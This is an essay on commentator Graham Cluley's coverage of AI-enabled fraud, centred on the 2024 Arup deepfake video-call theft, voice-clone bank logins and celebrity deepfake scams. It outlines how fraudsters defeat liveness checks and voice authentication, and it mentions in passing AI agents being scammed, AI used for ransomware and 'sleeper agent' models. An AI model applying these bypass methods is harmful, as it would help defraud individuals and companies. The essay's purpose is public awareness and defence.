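# Graham Cluley on AI-enabled fraud, deepfakes and cybercrime

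## Who Graham Cluley is and where he discusses AI crime

Graham Cluley is a British cybersecurity writer, speaker and podcaster. He has worked in computer security since the early 1990s. He first programmed antivirus software, then spoke for the companies that sold it, and has worked independently for more than a decade. Much of his recent work is about how criminals use generative AI, software that produces text, speech, pictures or video on request. He has covered fake executives on video calls, scam adverts that use a celebrity's face, and chatbots that write emails for fraudsters.

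Cluley mostly retells reports by journalists, police and security firms for a general audience, usually with jokes. Finding his own views therefore means going through hours of conversation and many short articles, some of which he writes for companies that sell protection against the threats he describes.

### From programmer to commentator

Cluley came to security through computer games, he recalled in an undated Infosecurity Magazine interview titled *Graham Cluley*. As a college student, he wrote text adventures and let people copy them freely. At the end of one, he asked players for £10 towards a trip to France, where he hoped to buy his girlfriend a supermarket trolley full of cheesy biscuits. Alan Solomon, whose company made Dr Solomon's Anti-Virus Toolkit, replied to Cluley, then about 22, with a packet of biscuits, a copy of the Toolkit and a job offer.

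He wrote the first Windows version of the Toolkit. SANS's speaker profile, *Graham Cluley*, credits him with creating the Toolkit itself, but Solomon already had a version, which he posted to Cluley. At a trade show in Birmingham in 1992, Cluley watched the sales staff demonstrate what he thought were the wrong features, tried giving a demonstration himself, and began to move gradually from programming to public speaking. He told Infosecurity Magazine that he was "kind of the missing link" between marketing people who did not understand malware and programmers who could not present.

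McAfee bought the company in 1998, and Cluley left about six weeks later because he lacked confidence in the management. He then spent about 13 years at Sophos, another antivirus firm, where he dealt with the press and ran Naked Security, a blog he helped to found, according to his *About* page. He left without a plan and some months later began earning a living from his own blog, grahamcluley.com. His WeLiveSecurity biography, *Graham Cluley*, also mentions work with law enforcement on investigations into hacking groups. He has spent most of his career explaining threats to people outside the security industry, and he brings that expertise to AI crime. He knows from the inside how attacks and security companies work, but he does not collect fraud statistics or test fakes in a laboratory.

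### Smashing Security

The older of his two podcasts began in December 2016, hosted by Cluley, his former colleague Carole Theriault, and Vanja Svajcer. Svajcer dropped out after ten episodes, and the others began inviting guests. Each speaker presents a news story while the others interject.

In *Smashing Security podcast #428*, Cluley told a typical story, about a dating-safety app called Tea that had leaked its users' photographs. He worked through the company's statements and the press reports. When Theriault wondered whether the women said to be flocking to the app were real, he replied, "I haven't verified that myself." At the end he told listeners to uninstall it. The advice was his own, the facts came from the company and the reporters, and much of the rest was banter. His remarks on AI fraud also need to be sorted into his own views, other people's reporting and banter.

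That episode, on 31 July 2025, was also Theriault's last as co-host. She said she had had a difficult year, that technology and security had grown into a "ginormous monster", and that keeping up took more and more time. She left open the possibility of returning as a guest. A week later, in Smashing Security's *Replit panics, and the AI that will kill you* (2025), Cluley confirmed that the show would continue. He has since been the only permanent host, joined by changing guests such as the journalist Danny Palmer (episode 467) and Quentyn Taylor (episode 474). A line from the show may therefore well be Theriault's if the episode predates August 2025, or may be a guest's if it is later.

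The transcripts make this harder because software produces them, and each carries a warning that it "probably contains mistakes, and has not been manually verified". In episode 428, for example, the sponsor Vanta becomes "Fanta" and Carole becomes "Kroll". In episode 429, a story about Replit, a company whose AI writes software, becomes "Rip Cord Panics". One of Theriault's jokes in episode 428 is worded slightly differently in the opening teaser and in the main conversation. The software can also put the break between speakers in the wrong place, which is a bigger problem for anyone quoting Cluley. At one point it gives Theriault the first word of an imaginary complaint from an app user and Cluley the rest, though one person was almost certainly speaking throughout. The transcripts are good enough to follow the general argument, but names, figures and exact phrases need checking against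 the recording or the report under discussion.

### The AI Fix

Cluley launched his second podcast on 26 June 2024 with a post, *Introducing… The AI Fix podcast*, in which he promised "a humorous look at the crazy world" of AI. His co-host was Mark Stockley, another technology veteran. Each week they covered several odd news items, and then each discussed one longer story.

In the 9 September 2025 episode of *The AI Fix*, according to Cluley and Stockley's show notes, Cluley explained that AI agents that browse the web easily fall for scams. The episode also covered criminals using Anthropic's programming tool Claude Code for ransomware attacks, alongside lighter items about an AI in a fax machine and a bird that stored data. A week earlier, he had told listeners why the coming AI apocalypse made him feel unusually upbeat, but that may not be his considered opinion. The show is better evidence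 of what he noticed and found absurd than of how likely he thinks anything is.

Cluley left The AI Fix after episode 85, on 27 January 2026. The notes to that episode in the Apple Podcasts listing for Stockley's *The AI Fix* credit both men as presenters. From episode 86, a week later, the notes credit only Stockley, who has a guest host, David Ruiz. Stockley is still the only presenter credited in the notes to a later 2026 episode, *The dark side of AI companions and the 1930s LLM*. Cluley had added no further episodes to his own site by July 2026. His page for the last one, *The AI Fix #85*, includes no farewell and gives no reason for his departure, so his motive is unknown. Opinions expressed on the show since February 2026 are those of Stockley and his guests.

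### Vendor articles, sponsors and speaking

Cluley also writes short articles for Bitdefender, which makes antivirus software, and Fortra, which sells security software and services to businesses. His site lists these articles alongside his podcasts and links to them on the companies' sites. They make up a large part of his writing on AI. Of the 24 AI items he listed for January to April 2026 and July to November 2026, ten link to one of these two companies. He has long written for security companies, and WeLiveSecurity, the blog of the antivirus company ESET, has 217 of his articles.

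These pieces are tidier than the podcasts, and it is clear who is speaking. Many of them report someone else's findings, as in "AI and cryptocurrency scams are costing Americans billions, FBI reports". They also overlap with the shows, so two appearances of a story in his work don't amount to two pieces of evidence for it. For example, on 8 December 2025 Cluley listed a Bitdefender article on how Elon Musk's chatbot Grok could help stalkers, and three days later he listed a Smashing Security episode with "Grok the stalker" in its title.

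The podcasts have sponsors, and the hosts read the adverts themselves. In episode 428, during an advert for Vanta, Cluley says that cybersecurity is "the number one concern for UK businesses", a finding from Vanta's own survey. Someone searching the transcripts could easily mistake this for his own view. Episode 467 included an interview with Mike Nichols of Elastic, a software company, about attackers and defenders who both use AI agents. It is unclear whether Elastic paid for the slot. An ad-free subscription to *Smashing Security* costs $4.99 a month.

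*The AI Fix* had a more awkward sponsor in Anthropic, which makes one of the AI systems that the hosts discussed. The notes to the episode about criminals using Claude Code also included an offer of half-price Claude subscriptions. The sponsorship does not seem to have made the hosts very deferential. In the notes to episode 78, from November 2025, they remarked that Anthropic had claimed to catch the first autonomous AI spy but failed "to provide much in the way of evidence".

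Cluley also sells keynote talks through his website. He says he has given more than 300 talks, to audiences that include NATO and large British companies. He trades as Cluley Associates Limited.

All of these customers have some interest in the public taking cybercrime seriously. A security company gains little from an article that calls a threat overblown, and conference organisers rarely book a speaker to tell the audience it can relax. This does not make any particular warning false, but his doubts deserve some extra weight because they go against his customers' commercial interests.

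### The terms

A deepfake is a video, image or audio recording made or altered with AI so that a person seems to say or do something they did not. A typical one shows a well-known investor recommending a scheme he has never heard of. Cluley uses the word for audio too, as in the "deepfake voice" of a 2023 episode title.

Voice cloning uses AI and a sample of someone's speech to generate new speech that sounds like them. A fraudster might use a clip from a young man's holiday video to generate a plea for bail money in his voice, then play it to his mother over the phone.

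Live face-swap software puts another person's face over the user's during a video call, so the fake can move and answer. An applicant for a remote job can use it to appear in an interview with someone else's face. A deepfake prepared in advance cannot do this because it can't respond to unexpected questions. A reporter for 404 Media, the technology outlet that produced the podcast episode *Meta's AI Chatbots Are a Disaster*, obtained videos of scammers using real-time deepfakes.

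Phishing means sending messages that pose as a trusted sender to obtain passwords, money or access. *Smashing Security podcast #459* covers an attack on Matt Mullenweg, co-founder of the website software WordPress. He faced a series of genuine Apple security alerts, a convincing call from a bogus support agent, and a fake web page that nearly fooled him. An attack like that needs no AI, so a rise in phishing is not necessarily due to AI.

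Business email compromise (BEC) is fraud in which a criminal poses as an executive or supplier to get a company to send money. In its simplest form, an accounts clerk receives an email that appears to be from the chief executive, asking for an urgent and confidential payment to a new account. The request can also arrive by other means. In the Hong Kong theft of 2024, a video call helped persuade the employee who paid.

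### His coverage since 2022

Cluley's coverage of AI began with fake people. In March 2022 he listed an episode about deepfakes on LinkedIn, the professional networking site. That June he wrote about Amazon's plan for its Alexa assistant to imitate a dead grandmother's voice and, six days later, about "deepfaking crooks" who applied for remote jobs to reach sensitive data. Episodes in February and March 2023 covered synthetic voices, with the March episode focusing on voices as passwords. In July 2023 he covered a fake version of Martin Lewis, the British consumer-finance broadcaster.

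The Hong Kong theft and the launch of The AI Fix both happened in 2024. In June 2025, Cluley listed an episode with "Fake Susies" in its title, and in November he listed one about a deepfake of the investor Warren Buffett. By then he was publishing something on AI nearly every week.

In 2026, Cluley's coverage focused more on financial losses and on AI systems themselves. He wrote for Fortra in January about a World Economic Forum finding that AI had become the fastest-growing cyber risk, and in April about the FBI's count of losses to AI and cryptocurrency scams. His work from July onwards included a Bitdefender article on an OpenAI system that hacked the AI company Hugging Face and a Fortra article on AI-assisted phishing. A September episode of Smashing Security covered an AI that helps thieves steal iPhones. In November, one episode covered banks' fear of AI agents, which are programs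 that carry out tasks on their own, and another covered models that might be "sleeper agents".

Cluley's apparent shift from worrying about fake faces to worrying about the AI systems themselves partly reflects which tags the entries come from. The entries for 2022 and 2023 come from his site's tag for deepfakes and those for late 2026 from its much broader tag for artificial intelligence, so the later list was bound to look more varied. He was also still covering fakes in 2026, such as Facebook adverts that used a finance expert's face to draw people into bogus investment groups, nearly three years after the fake Martin Lewis.

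## The 2024 Hong Kong video-call theft and Cluley's doubts about it

In January 2024, criminals tricked an employee of Arup, a British engineering and design firm, into sending them HK$200 million (about US$25.6 million) from its Hong Kong office. The employee had joined a video call with people who appeared to be the firm's chief financial officer and several colleagues. Police said these people were all deepfakes. The theft has since become a standard example of deepfake fraud against companies. Cluley discussed it on Smashing Security a few days after the police made it public. Nobody outside the investigation knew then that the victim was Arup, and Cluley wasn't sure he believed the story.

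### How the criminals got the money

The theft began in mid-January with a message to an employee in the finance department. Kong reported in *‘Everyone looked real’*, a South China Morning Post article, that the message appeared to come from the chief financial officer in Britain and concerned a secret transaction. The employee suspected fraud, but the message also included an invitation to a video meeting, which offered a way to check.

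The meeting had four to six other participants, according to The Standard's *200m lost following CFOs order in meeting*. Some resembled head-office finance staff whom the employee recognised. The employee had a chance to speak only for a short self-introduction. The supposed finance chief then gave instructions about investments and ended the meeting abruptly. Senior Inspector Tyler Chan said in The Standard's *HK's first deepfake video conference scam involving HK$200 million* that this works because subordinates rarely interrupt their bosses, and a boss who rushes off leaves no time for questions.

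Besides holding the video call, the fraudsters sent further payment instructions through a messaging app, according to the Hong Kong Government's *LCQ9*, a written answer to the city's legislature in June 2024. They also approached other Hong Kong staff through WhatsApp, email and one-to-one video calls. The employee made 15 transfers to five local bank accounts and discovered the fraud only after contacting the head office in Britain.

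Reports differ on how long the fraud took. South China Morning Post's *UK multinational Arup confirmed as victim of HK$200 million deepfake scam* puts the 15 transfers within one week in January. The Standard does too, and adds that another week passed before the employee contacted headquarters, but the same article opens by saying that the company lost the money over a month. Prakash (2024), in *A deepfake ‘CFO’ tricked the British design firm*, writes that the whole affair lasted a week, from the first message to the company's own inquiries. The firmest date is 29 January, when the police received the report, according to a police statement carried by Hong Kong Free Press. The money had gone by then. If the first message arrived in mid-January, about two weeks is the best estimate.

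Later retellings have simplified the story. Colman, in *Why detecting dangerous AI is key to keeping trust alive* (2025), wrote that the employee noticed nothing unusual and paid after a "thorough discussion". According to the police, the employee was suspicious and there was no discussion. Colman runs Reality Defender, a deepfake-detection company, and his version makes the fakes sound more capable than they needed to be.

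### What Cluley said in episode 358

Cluley told the story in *Smashing Security podcast #358* on 8 February 2024, to Theriault and a guest, Lianne Potter of the podcast Compromising Positions. The show notes list Kong's article as his source on the theft.

Cluley thought the first message should have made the employee suspicious, because a large company ought to have a stricter procedure for moving money than an email from the finance chief. Theriault disagreed. If the boss often sent such orders, she said, nobody would "bat an eyelid" at another one. Cluley gave the employee credit for trying to check. He argued that a video call is "a little bit more convincing because you're having a conversation with somebody", and you can ask them questions. By his account, the employee was finally reassured because the finance chief appeared alongside other senior staff, who looked and sounded familiar,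 and some outsiders.

Theriault gave the best explanation of why a group reassures people. She said you ask fewer questions in front of 15 people than in front of one because you don't want to look like an idiot. Cluley added that you would also be less likely to ask someone to stand on one leg or recite the alphabet backwards. This explanation fits the police account better than Cluley's point about conversation, since the employee hardly spoke with anyone on the call. A group also makes it easier to pass off a recording as a live call, because nobody expects everyone in a large meeting to speak to them.

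To show that the technology was not new, Cluley described a deepfake video that the bank HSBC had made about five years earlier. It showed Rachel Riley, who does the arithmetic on the British television quiz Countdown, confessing that she was bad at maths and got the answers through an earpiece. HSBC wanted to warn its staff and customers not to trust a video merely because they recognised the speaker. Cluley then pointed out that HSBC's name refers to Hong Kong and Shanghai, and invited listeners to "make your own guesses" about the unnamed victim. He was joking, and the victim was not HSBC. The Riley video was good evidence that someone could fake a famous broadcaster years before the theft, but weaker evidence that a gang could fake several little-known managers in one meeting, which was the new part of the police's story.

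Cluley then asked what he called his "actual question": "How do the police actually know that what they're saying happened, happened?" The police had arrested nobody. He suggested instead that the real finance chief and his colleagues might have told the employee to move the money, or that the employee might have been in on it and blamed deepfakes afterwards. He said this was "very convenient", and compared it with companies blaming a state-sponsored hacking group for a breach to avoid admitting their own failings.

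Theriault asked where the money was now. She told Cluley that he was following the advice they gave everyone, to trust nothing, but that he did sound like a crazy person. He replied that he was only asking questions. That is a fair description, since he had just relayed the police account at length, doubted whether anyone had proved it, and offered no evidence for either alternative.

### What the police and Arup have confirmed

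The police gave a fairly specific account from the start. Acting Senior Superintendent Baron Chan said that the criminals had found footage of the executives on YouTube and used deepfake technology to imitate their voices. He said the videos were recordings and involved no interaction with the victim. This answers one objection, that faking several people who can all hold a conversation would be very hard, because the gang only had to prepare a video and play it.

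But the police seem to have inferred much of this. The Guardian's *Company worker in Hong Kong pays out £20m* (2024) described Chan as "speculating" that the fraudster had used AI, and said the employee "claimed" to have been duped. Four months later, the Hong Kong government still said the police "believed" the criminals had generated the meeting from public clips. The police have not published a recording of the call or a technical analysis of one. They also have not explained how the fraudsters could have held one-to-one video calls with other staff. If those calls took place, either they were recordings too, which would be odd in a private conversation, or the gang could also produce a fake that was able to reply.

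Arup identified itself as the victim on 17 May 2024. "We can confirm that fake voices and images were used," a spokesperson told Fortune, adding that nobody had compromised the firm's internal systems. ENR's *Engineer Arup Is Identified as Deepfake Phishing Scheme Victim* reports that Arup said it could not go into details during the investigation. Arup's *Financial Statement 2024* (2025) adds that the criminals also used fake signatures, which most retellings leave out. The fraud therefore seems to have involved forged paperwork as well as a convincing call. Arup (2024) put the total cost, including associated expenses, at £25.4 million.

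Arup's statements make Cluley's first alternative, that the real finance chief gave the orders, very unlikely, and nothing published supports it. If it were true, Arup would have blamed outsiders for its own executive's theft, first to reporters and then in its annual report.

The second alternative is harder for outsiders to rule out, because a dishonest employee and a deceived one would tell the same story. But Arup's chief information officer, Rob Greig, said in the World Economic Forum's *‘This happens more frequently than people realize’* (2025) that staff "were deceived into believing they were carrying out genuine transactions". The approaches to other Hong Kong staff also make it less likely that one person invented the fakes. Neither point rules out inside help, but nobody has published any evidence of it.

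Cluley's remark about convenient excuses could apply to the company as well as the employee, since a firm that falls for an unprecedented deepfake looks less careless than one that falls for an email. Yet Greig played the technology down. He called the theft "technology-enhanced social engineering", meaning the manipulation of people rather than computers, and said "deepfake" was a glamorous-sounding word for someone pretending to be someone else. After the theft, he spent about 45 minutes making a live deepfake of himself with open-source software, and did not find the result particularly convincing. Colman's article gives the same 45 minutes as the time needed to make a "convincing" one.

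Hong Kong police have made arrests in other deepfake cases. In August 2023, they arrested nine people suspected of using a face-swapping program to apply for loans in other people's names. In late 2024, they broke up a romance-baiting syndicate and arrested 27 people, according to the Hong Kong Government's *LCQ21*. That December 2024 answer reports no arrests over the faked company executives. Arup's next accounts called the fraud "resolved", as reported in Building's *Accounts show firm has shelled out more than £43m on cost-cutting*, and recorded no further exceptional cost, but that may only mean the firm had finished accounting for it. Neither the government's answers nor Arup's statements describe any forensic evidence, so Cluley's question about how the police knew remains partly open, although both of his alternatives look much weaker than they did in February 2024.

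He does not seem to have returned to the case at any length. The 23 May 2024 episode of Smashing Security, the first after Arup came forward, was advertised as covering deleted iPhone photos and Scarlett Johansson's voice. No later title in the list of deepfake items on his site, which runs to May 2026, mentions Arup or the theft. He may have mentioned the case in passing, but he apparently never published a piece withdrawing or repeating his doubts.

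### A deepfake that police identified by eye

The day before Arup came forward, Smashing Security released episode 372, in which Theriault described a Pennsylvania case where doubts about an alleged deepfake proved justified. In 2020, someone anonymously sent cheerleading coaches a video that appeared to show members of the squad vaping and drinking. Some of the girls' families also reported harassing messages. The girls said the video was fake. Police traced the messages to the home of another cheerleader, charged her mother with harassment, and told the press that the mother had used deepfakes to get her daughter's rivals thrown off the team. News outlets around the world reported the story.

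A deepfake specialist soon objected that the video showed a cloud of vapour and a hand moving across a face, which would take an expert a huge amount of work to fake. When the Daily Dot, a news site, asked the police how they had established that the video was altered, they said they had relied on the "naked eye" and hoped the mother would explain her methods in court. The police had also waited about a year to ask for the phone of the girl who complained, and by then she had a new one and had deleted her social media accounts. Prosecutors dropped the deepfake allegation shortly before the trial, but in March 2022 the court convicted the mother of harassing three girls from secret phone numbers.

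Cluley mostly reacted to what Theriault told him. When he heard the original accusation, he said, "Pretty impressive mom to use that sort of deepfake technology". After Theriault described the specialist's objection, Cluley concluded that a cheerleader's mother with a smartphone could not have made such a fake. One still image was a Snapchat screenshot that someone had altered with basic editing tools, which he compared to Microsoft Paint. He also asked whether the mother admitted sending the pictures, and learned that she had given different answers in different interviews. Theriault suspected that the mother had found real footage and sent it to the coaches, and that the girls had then called it fake to avoid trouble. Cluley said that sounded plausible. Theriault also suggested that the district attorney had wanted headlines in an election year. Cluley called the story crazy but did not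 make that accusation himself.

If Theriault was right about the girls, they had used the excuse that Cluley had imagined for the Hong Kong employee. The police then made it worse by accepting without proof the claim that the video was fake. The Pennsylvania case is a good reason to ask how investigators know that something is fake, but not to suspect that the Hong Kong police made the same mistake, because the evidence was different. In Hong Kong, HK$200 million had left the company, and the firm whose executives appeared on the call said that the voices and images were fake. In Pennsylvania, the people who denied that the video was real could get into trouble over it.

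The Pennsylvania video was shown on television, so outsiders could examine it, but nobody outside the Hong Kong investigation appears to have seen the Arup call. Even with a recording, software might not settle whether the call was a deepfake. Soon after the theft, The Standard reported an estimate by Sam Lam, an associate vice president at Hong Kong College of Technology, that local efforts to detect deepfakes with AI were over 70 percent accurate. Colman puts people's own accuracy at 55 to 60 percent, barely better than guessing. Firmer proof would come from finding the original clips that someone altered, which requires a copy of the fake, or from finding the software and files on a suspect's computer, which usually requires an arrest.

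### Head movements and phone calls

Hong Kong police advised people to ask a suspicious caller to move their head. In episode 358, Cluley said he doubted that this would always work. He said it might expose a recording, but an actor using a live face swap could move his head as asked.

Potter replied that deepfakes sometimes still have a "weird halo" around the head. Someone then joked that a scammer would blame a bad connection. The transcript attributes the joke to Potter, but the speaker addresses her by name, so it was probably Cluley or Theriault.

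On the day the episode came out, Cluley also published a more sober version of this point in Tripwire's *Surge in deepfake “Face Swap” attacks puts remote identity verification at risk*. Banks and other companies that check identities online often use a "liveness" test, in which the applicant looks into a webcam and perhaps turns their head. Cluley explained that a criminal can defeat such a test with a live face swap by feeding the altered video into a virtual camera, a program that the computer treats as a real webcam. He was summarising research from iProov, a biometrics company that reported a 704 percent rise in face-swap attacks between the first and second halves of 2023. iProov had a commercial interest in reporting such a rise, but the weakness has lasted. The World Economic Forum's *Unmasking Cybercrime* (2026) still treats face swaps as a threat to remote identity checks, and in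 May 2026 Smashing Security interviewed a researcher whose deepfake clone had won a job offer after a video interview.

Cluley's objection was right, but the police had reason to suggest the test. Turning far to one side can still distort a face swap, and Prakash recommends it along with asking the caller to change the lighting or pick up a pencil. The test can give useful evidence that a caller is fake, but very little that a caller is real. If the police are right that the video in the Arup case was a recording, the test would have exposed it. But it would have been socially difficult for the employee to interrupt a meeting of senior managers and ask the finance chief to move his head.

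A better check is to leave the call and contact the person through a separate channel you already know is theirs. In episode 358, before Cluley had reached the video call in his account, Theriault said she would ring the finance chief's mobile. Cluley agreed that this could work if the employee had the number. The Hong Kong government also advises phoning to verify requests for money, though it mentions only requests from relatives and friends. Colman recommends calling back on numbers the company has verified in advance and requiring a delay before large payments. This advice is more persuasive coming from him because it does not require detection software.

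The employee tried to check the first message by following a link the criminals had supplied. Contacting headquarters separately eventually exposed the fraud, and could have done so before the first transfer. Cluley gave another example of criminals supplying a fake way to check for fraud. Hong Kong police had urged the public to look up suspicious accounts on Scameter, their online scam checker. He warned listeners that the year before, scammers posing as police had sent people links to a fake Scameter app that stole their money and personal details.

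Calling back works equally well against a recording, a live face swap, a cloned voice or an ordinary fraudulent email, because the employee doesn't have to judge whether a face is real. It can still fail if the criminal controls the executive's phone, or if staff are afraid to question an order. It also wouldn't have helped if Cluley's first alternative had been true, because the real finance chief would have confirmed his own instructions. To protect against a dishonest executive, a company needs a second person with the authority to refuse the payment.

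## Cloned voices and faces used against the public and employers

The Arup theft was unusual for its size and for the number of people the criminals impersonated. Most of the impersonations Cluley has covered involve a single voice or face, and the target is more likely to be a bank, a fan or a recruiter. It is doubtful whether AI contributed much to some of these cases.

### Voices as passwords

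In early 2023, the journalist Joseph Cox used a clone of his voice to get into his own account at Lloyds Bank. Dinah Davis, a guest who sits on the board of a Canadian cybersecurity training organisation, told the story that March in Smashing Security's *TikTok, wiretapping, and your deepfake voice is your password*. Cox gave samples of his speech to ElevenLabs, a voice-cloning company. He then called the bank's automated line and used only generated clips to give his reason for calling, his date of birth and the required phrase, "my voice is my password". The bank's system accepted the clone, and Cox could see his balance and his recent transactions and transfers.

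This attack depended heavily on the quality of the fake, because there was nobody on the line to fluster or charm. It also depended on a weak check, since the bank asked only for a date of birth besides the voice. Criminals can often find or buy a date of birth, but Cox still had an easier job than a thief because he knew his own and could record as many voice samples as he liked. Davis did not say that Cox had moved any money.

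Cluley already disliked voice passwords. Davis began by asking the hosts which biometric checks they used. Cluley said he used fingerprints on his phone and added, "I don't bank with anyone who asks to hear my voice." The show had objected to voice passwords more than 200 episodes earlier, in *No! My voice is not my password*. After hearing about Cox, Cluley suggested that banks could make customers put on a funny accent, because criminals would have samples only of their normal speech. Davis didn't think that would matter. Her more serious objection was that you can't change your fingerprint once somebody has copied it, and the same is true of a voice. She would accept a voice only as a second check.

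### Calls in a familiar voice

Criminals also use the same software to fool people, calling a victim in the cloned voice of a relative or colleague and claiming an emergency that needs money at once. Some also disguise their number so that the victim's phone displays one they trust. Short, panicky calls suit prepared clips, which can't answer questions, but software that alters a speaker's voice live removes that limit.

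Cluley seems to have said little about these calls. His fullest comment came in July 2023, in *Deepfake Martin Lewis, and a deadly jog in the park*, when Theriault asked what she should do if he were on holiday and a deepfake of him rang her, begging for help. "You'd probably ask me a deeply embarrassing personal question," he said, one only the two of them could answer. Theriault pointed out that it would have to be something they had never mentioned on the podcast.

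Asking a private question is good advice for people who know each other well, because they don't have to judge the voice. But a frightened parent may not think to do it, and a criminal who has read the family's messages may know the answer. Ringing the relative back on their usual number is simpler. The question is most useful when that fails, for example because the caller says they have lost their phone.

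Cluley lets calls from numbers he doesn't recognise go to voicemail. He was teasing Theriault when he told her that never answering the phone was "the ultimate defence", but voicemail does give people time to think. Screening calls this way won't help if the criminal has copied a number they recognise.

In June 2025, Cluley covered a case in which someone posing as Susie Wiles, Donald Trump's chief of staff, texted and called US senators, governors and business executives. The Wall Street Journal reported that the voice on the calls sounded like hers. The impersonator asked a member of Congress to suggest people for Trump to pardon, and asked someone else to transfer cash. Some recipients became suspicious because they didn't recognize the number, or because "Wiles" wanted to move the conversation to Telegram, a messaging app.

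Cluley wasn't convinced that AI was involved. "I'm always suspicious when people say, 'Oh, it was deepfake,'" he said, because it could be someone who was good at accents. The show notes to *Fake Susies, flawed systems, and fruity fixes for anxiety* raise the same doubt. His doubt was reasonable, since the reports he cited offered no evidence of cloning beyond the resemblance. The impersonator also had the private phone numbers of Wiles's contacts, which voice software doesn't supply. Cluley said nobody yet knew how the impersonator got them. Wiles had reportedly told people that someone had hacked her phone, and Cluley also suggested an old data leak or a company that sells personal data.

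Cluley advised people to double-check any message that seems to come from someone in authority, as some recipients had done by contacting the real Wiles. This works whether the caller is using AI or is a human impersonator, so his advice holds despite his doubt about the technology.

He was harder on Wiles herself. He opened the story by asking whether suffering repeated hacks is misfortune or carelessness, and noted that Iranian hackers had broken into her email during the 2024 campaign. Theriault objected that he was making it sound like her fault, when she might have had little help from the government's security staff. The transcript of this exchange is on Cluley's site under a different episode, *City Jerks, AI animals, and is the BBC hacking again?*, and a few lines appear under the wrong speaker.

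In *Digital arrest scams and stream-jacking* (November 2024), Cluley described a scam that succeeded without imitating anyone the victim knew. A neurologist in Lucknow, India, answered a call from a man posing as the telecoms regulator. A supposed senior policeman then joined the call and accused her of laundering money for human traffickers. He offered her "digital custody", which meant staying at home while the police watched her through her phone. Her phone had no camera, so she bought one that did. She obeyed for seven days, lied to her hospital about being ill, and hid under the bed when her uncle visited. After a fake trial on Skype, she transferred her savings to "verify" her identity.

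Cluley didn't mention AI in this story. The callers relied on the neurologist's fear of the police and on details of her life they had found on social media. When Theriault said the call smelled of "horseshit", Cluley reminded her that she had quickly pulled over for a policeman in New Hampshire. He also thought the Indian police were unsympathetic to laugh when the neurologist reported the crime. He was much kinder to her than to Wiles, perhaps because he expects more of someone who runs the White House.

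### O2's AI grandmother

In the same episode, Theriault described "Daisy", an AI launched by the British phone company O2. It answers scammers' calls in the synthetic voice of a rambling old lady and keeps them talking for as long as possible. Cluley had apparently presented the same story two days earlier on The AI Fix, in *Beware of the superintelligence, and a spam-eating AI super gran*.

He liked the idea. He said Daisy sounded very convincing to someone who had done technical support for elderly relatives, and that a scammer talking to her couldn't be robbing a real grandmother.

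The evidence that Daisy works is thin. O2 said it had kept "numerous" fraudsters on the line for 40 minutes at a time. Theriault remarked that this could mean three of them, and Cluley said that numerous "means a number". O2 would have needed to say how many calls Daisy took, and preferably whether its customers then lost less money. Wasting callers' time also hurts a gang only while human callers are its main expense, and a gang that automates its calls could make more of them for very little money. The callers may also be victims, as Cluley had just said that some workers in the call centres behind the Indian scams may be there against their will.

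Theriault advised listeners to leave scam-baiting to people who know what they are doing, and to report suspicious texts and calls instead. O2 said it had blocked 89 million texts the year before, partly thanks to such reports. This is also the company's own figure, but it gives some idea of the scale. Cluley admitted that he probably wouldn't report a scam, and said he felt bad about it.

### Celebrity adverts and a fake romance

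In the July 2023 episode, Theriault showed Cluley a video advert in which Martin Lewis appeared to recommend an investment project backed by Elon Musk. At first Cluley found it "a little bit stilted", but it looked and sounded like Lewis, and he thought people would believe Lewis was talking into his webcam. Theriault added that many people would see it on a phone while scrolling through social media.

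The fake therefore didn't have to be very good. Criminals had already been using Lewis's name and picture in adverts for six or seven years. He had sued Facebook for defamation over the adverts in 2018, but dropped the case when Facebook agreed to fund an anti-scam project. The criminals had been attracted all along by the trust Lewis had earned by helping people save money, and the deepfake let them add a personal recommendation in his voice.

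Neither host gave a figure for the losses. Cluley called the advert "scandalous" but did not criticise Facebook or any other platform for showing such adverts. Cluley could hardly believe it when Theriault said that friends of Lewis had put money into the scheme, and she suggested that they might not be technical. An angry speech about criminals who steal from vulnerable people appears under Cluley's name in the transcript, but the speaker is Lewis, in a clip, so it is not evidence of whom Cluley blames.

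Theriault then asked Cluley what he would do about a deepfake of himself giving terrible security advice. He said he could tell people that anything he had authorised would be on his own website, though he conceded that someone might hack it one day. This helps people who think to check, but someone who already trusts the face in an advert has little reason to. He also worried that guilty politicians would dismiss genuine recordings as deepfakes, so he was already wary of convenient excuses seven months before he suspected one in the Hong Kong case.

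Cluley continued to cover this sort of advert. In August 2024, he wrote for Bitdefender about an investment scam that used deepfakes of Keir Starmer, the British prime minister, and Prince William. In November 2025, *Tinder's camera roll and the Buffett deepfake* (2025), with Ron Eddings as the guest, covered a deepfake of Warren Buffett.

Cluley's fullest account of a single victim is *No, Brad Pitt isn't in love with you* (2025), another Bitdefender article. Anne, a French interior designer in her fifties, joined Instagram in early 2023 and liked a picture of the actor. Someone posing as Pitt's mother then chatted with her for months before introducing her "son". He seemed embarrassed and uninterested at first, but later sent poems, and then photographs of himself in a hospital bed, supposedly with kidney cancer. He asked for help with his treatment, claiming that his separation from Angelina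 Jolie had frozen his bank accounts.

Anne hesitated, so the criminals sent her bank statements and medical documents, and a man posing as Pitt's manager phoned to say that Pitt adored her. Her daughter warned her that it was a scam. When newspapers printed pictures of the real Pitt with his girlfriend, Anne tried to end the relationship. A supposed doctor then told her that Pitt had taken an overdose, and she received a fake news report in which he declared his love for a woman called Anne. She broke it off in June 2024, but a fake FBI agent then offered to find the culprits. She had sent €830,000 in all. She told French television that she was penniless and homeless, and Cluley reports that she has attempted suicide three times.

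The fakes mattered most when Anne searched the internet for the hospital photographs, found no match, and concluded that Pitt had taken them just for her. Such a search is a sensible way to catch a scammer using stolen pictures, but it can't detect newly made ones. Otherwise the fraud relied on affection and on supporting characters who appeared whenever Anne had doubts. It lasted well over a year, which gave the criminals time to recover from mistakes, and they used urgency only occasionally, as with the supposed overdose.

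It is uncertain how much AI the criminals used. Cluley wrote that Anne "didn't know about deepfakes", but also that she didn't know people could edit documents and photographs with Photoshop. Four days later, the notes to The AI Fix's *Fake Brad Pitt and why AI means we will lose our jobs* described the fraudster as "someone who owns a copy of Photoshop". That seems about right for the hospital photographs and bank statements. The fake news report is more likely to have been made with AI, though Cluley doesn't say how the criminals made it.

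Cluley blames the criminals and sympathizes with Anne, whom many viewers had mocked after she told her story on television. But the only remedy he suggests in the article is for people like her to learn more about online fraud. He says nothing about Instagram, where the criminals found her, or about the banks that sent €830,000 abroad for her. Her daughter had already told her the truth and failed to convince her, so it is doubtful that knowing about deepfakes would have been enough. A bank might have had a better chance of stopping the fraud if it had delayed the first €100,000 transfer and asked what it was for.

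### Job applicants

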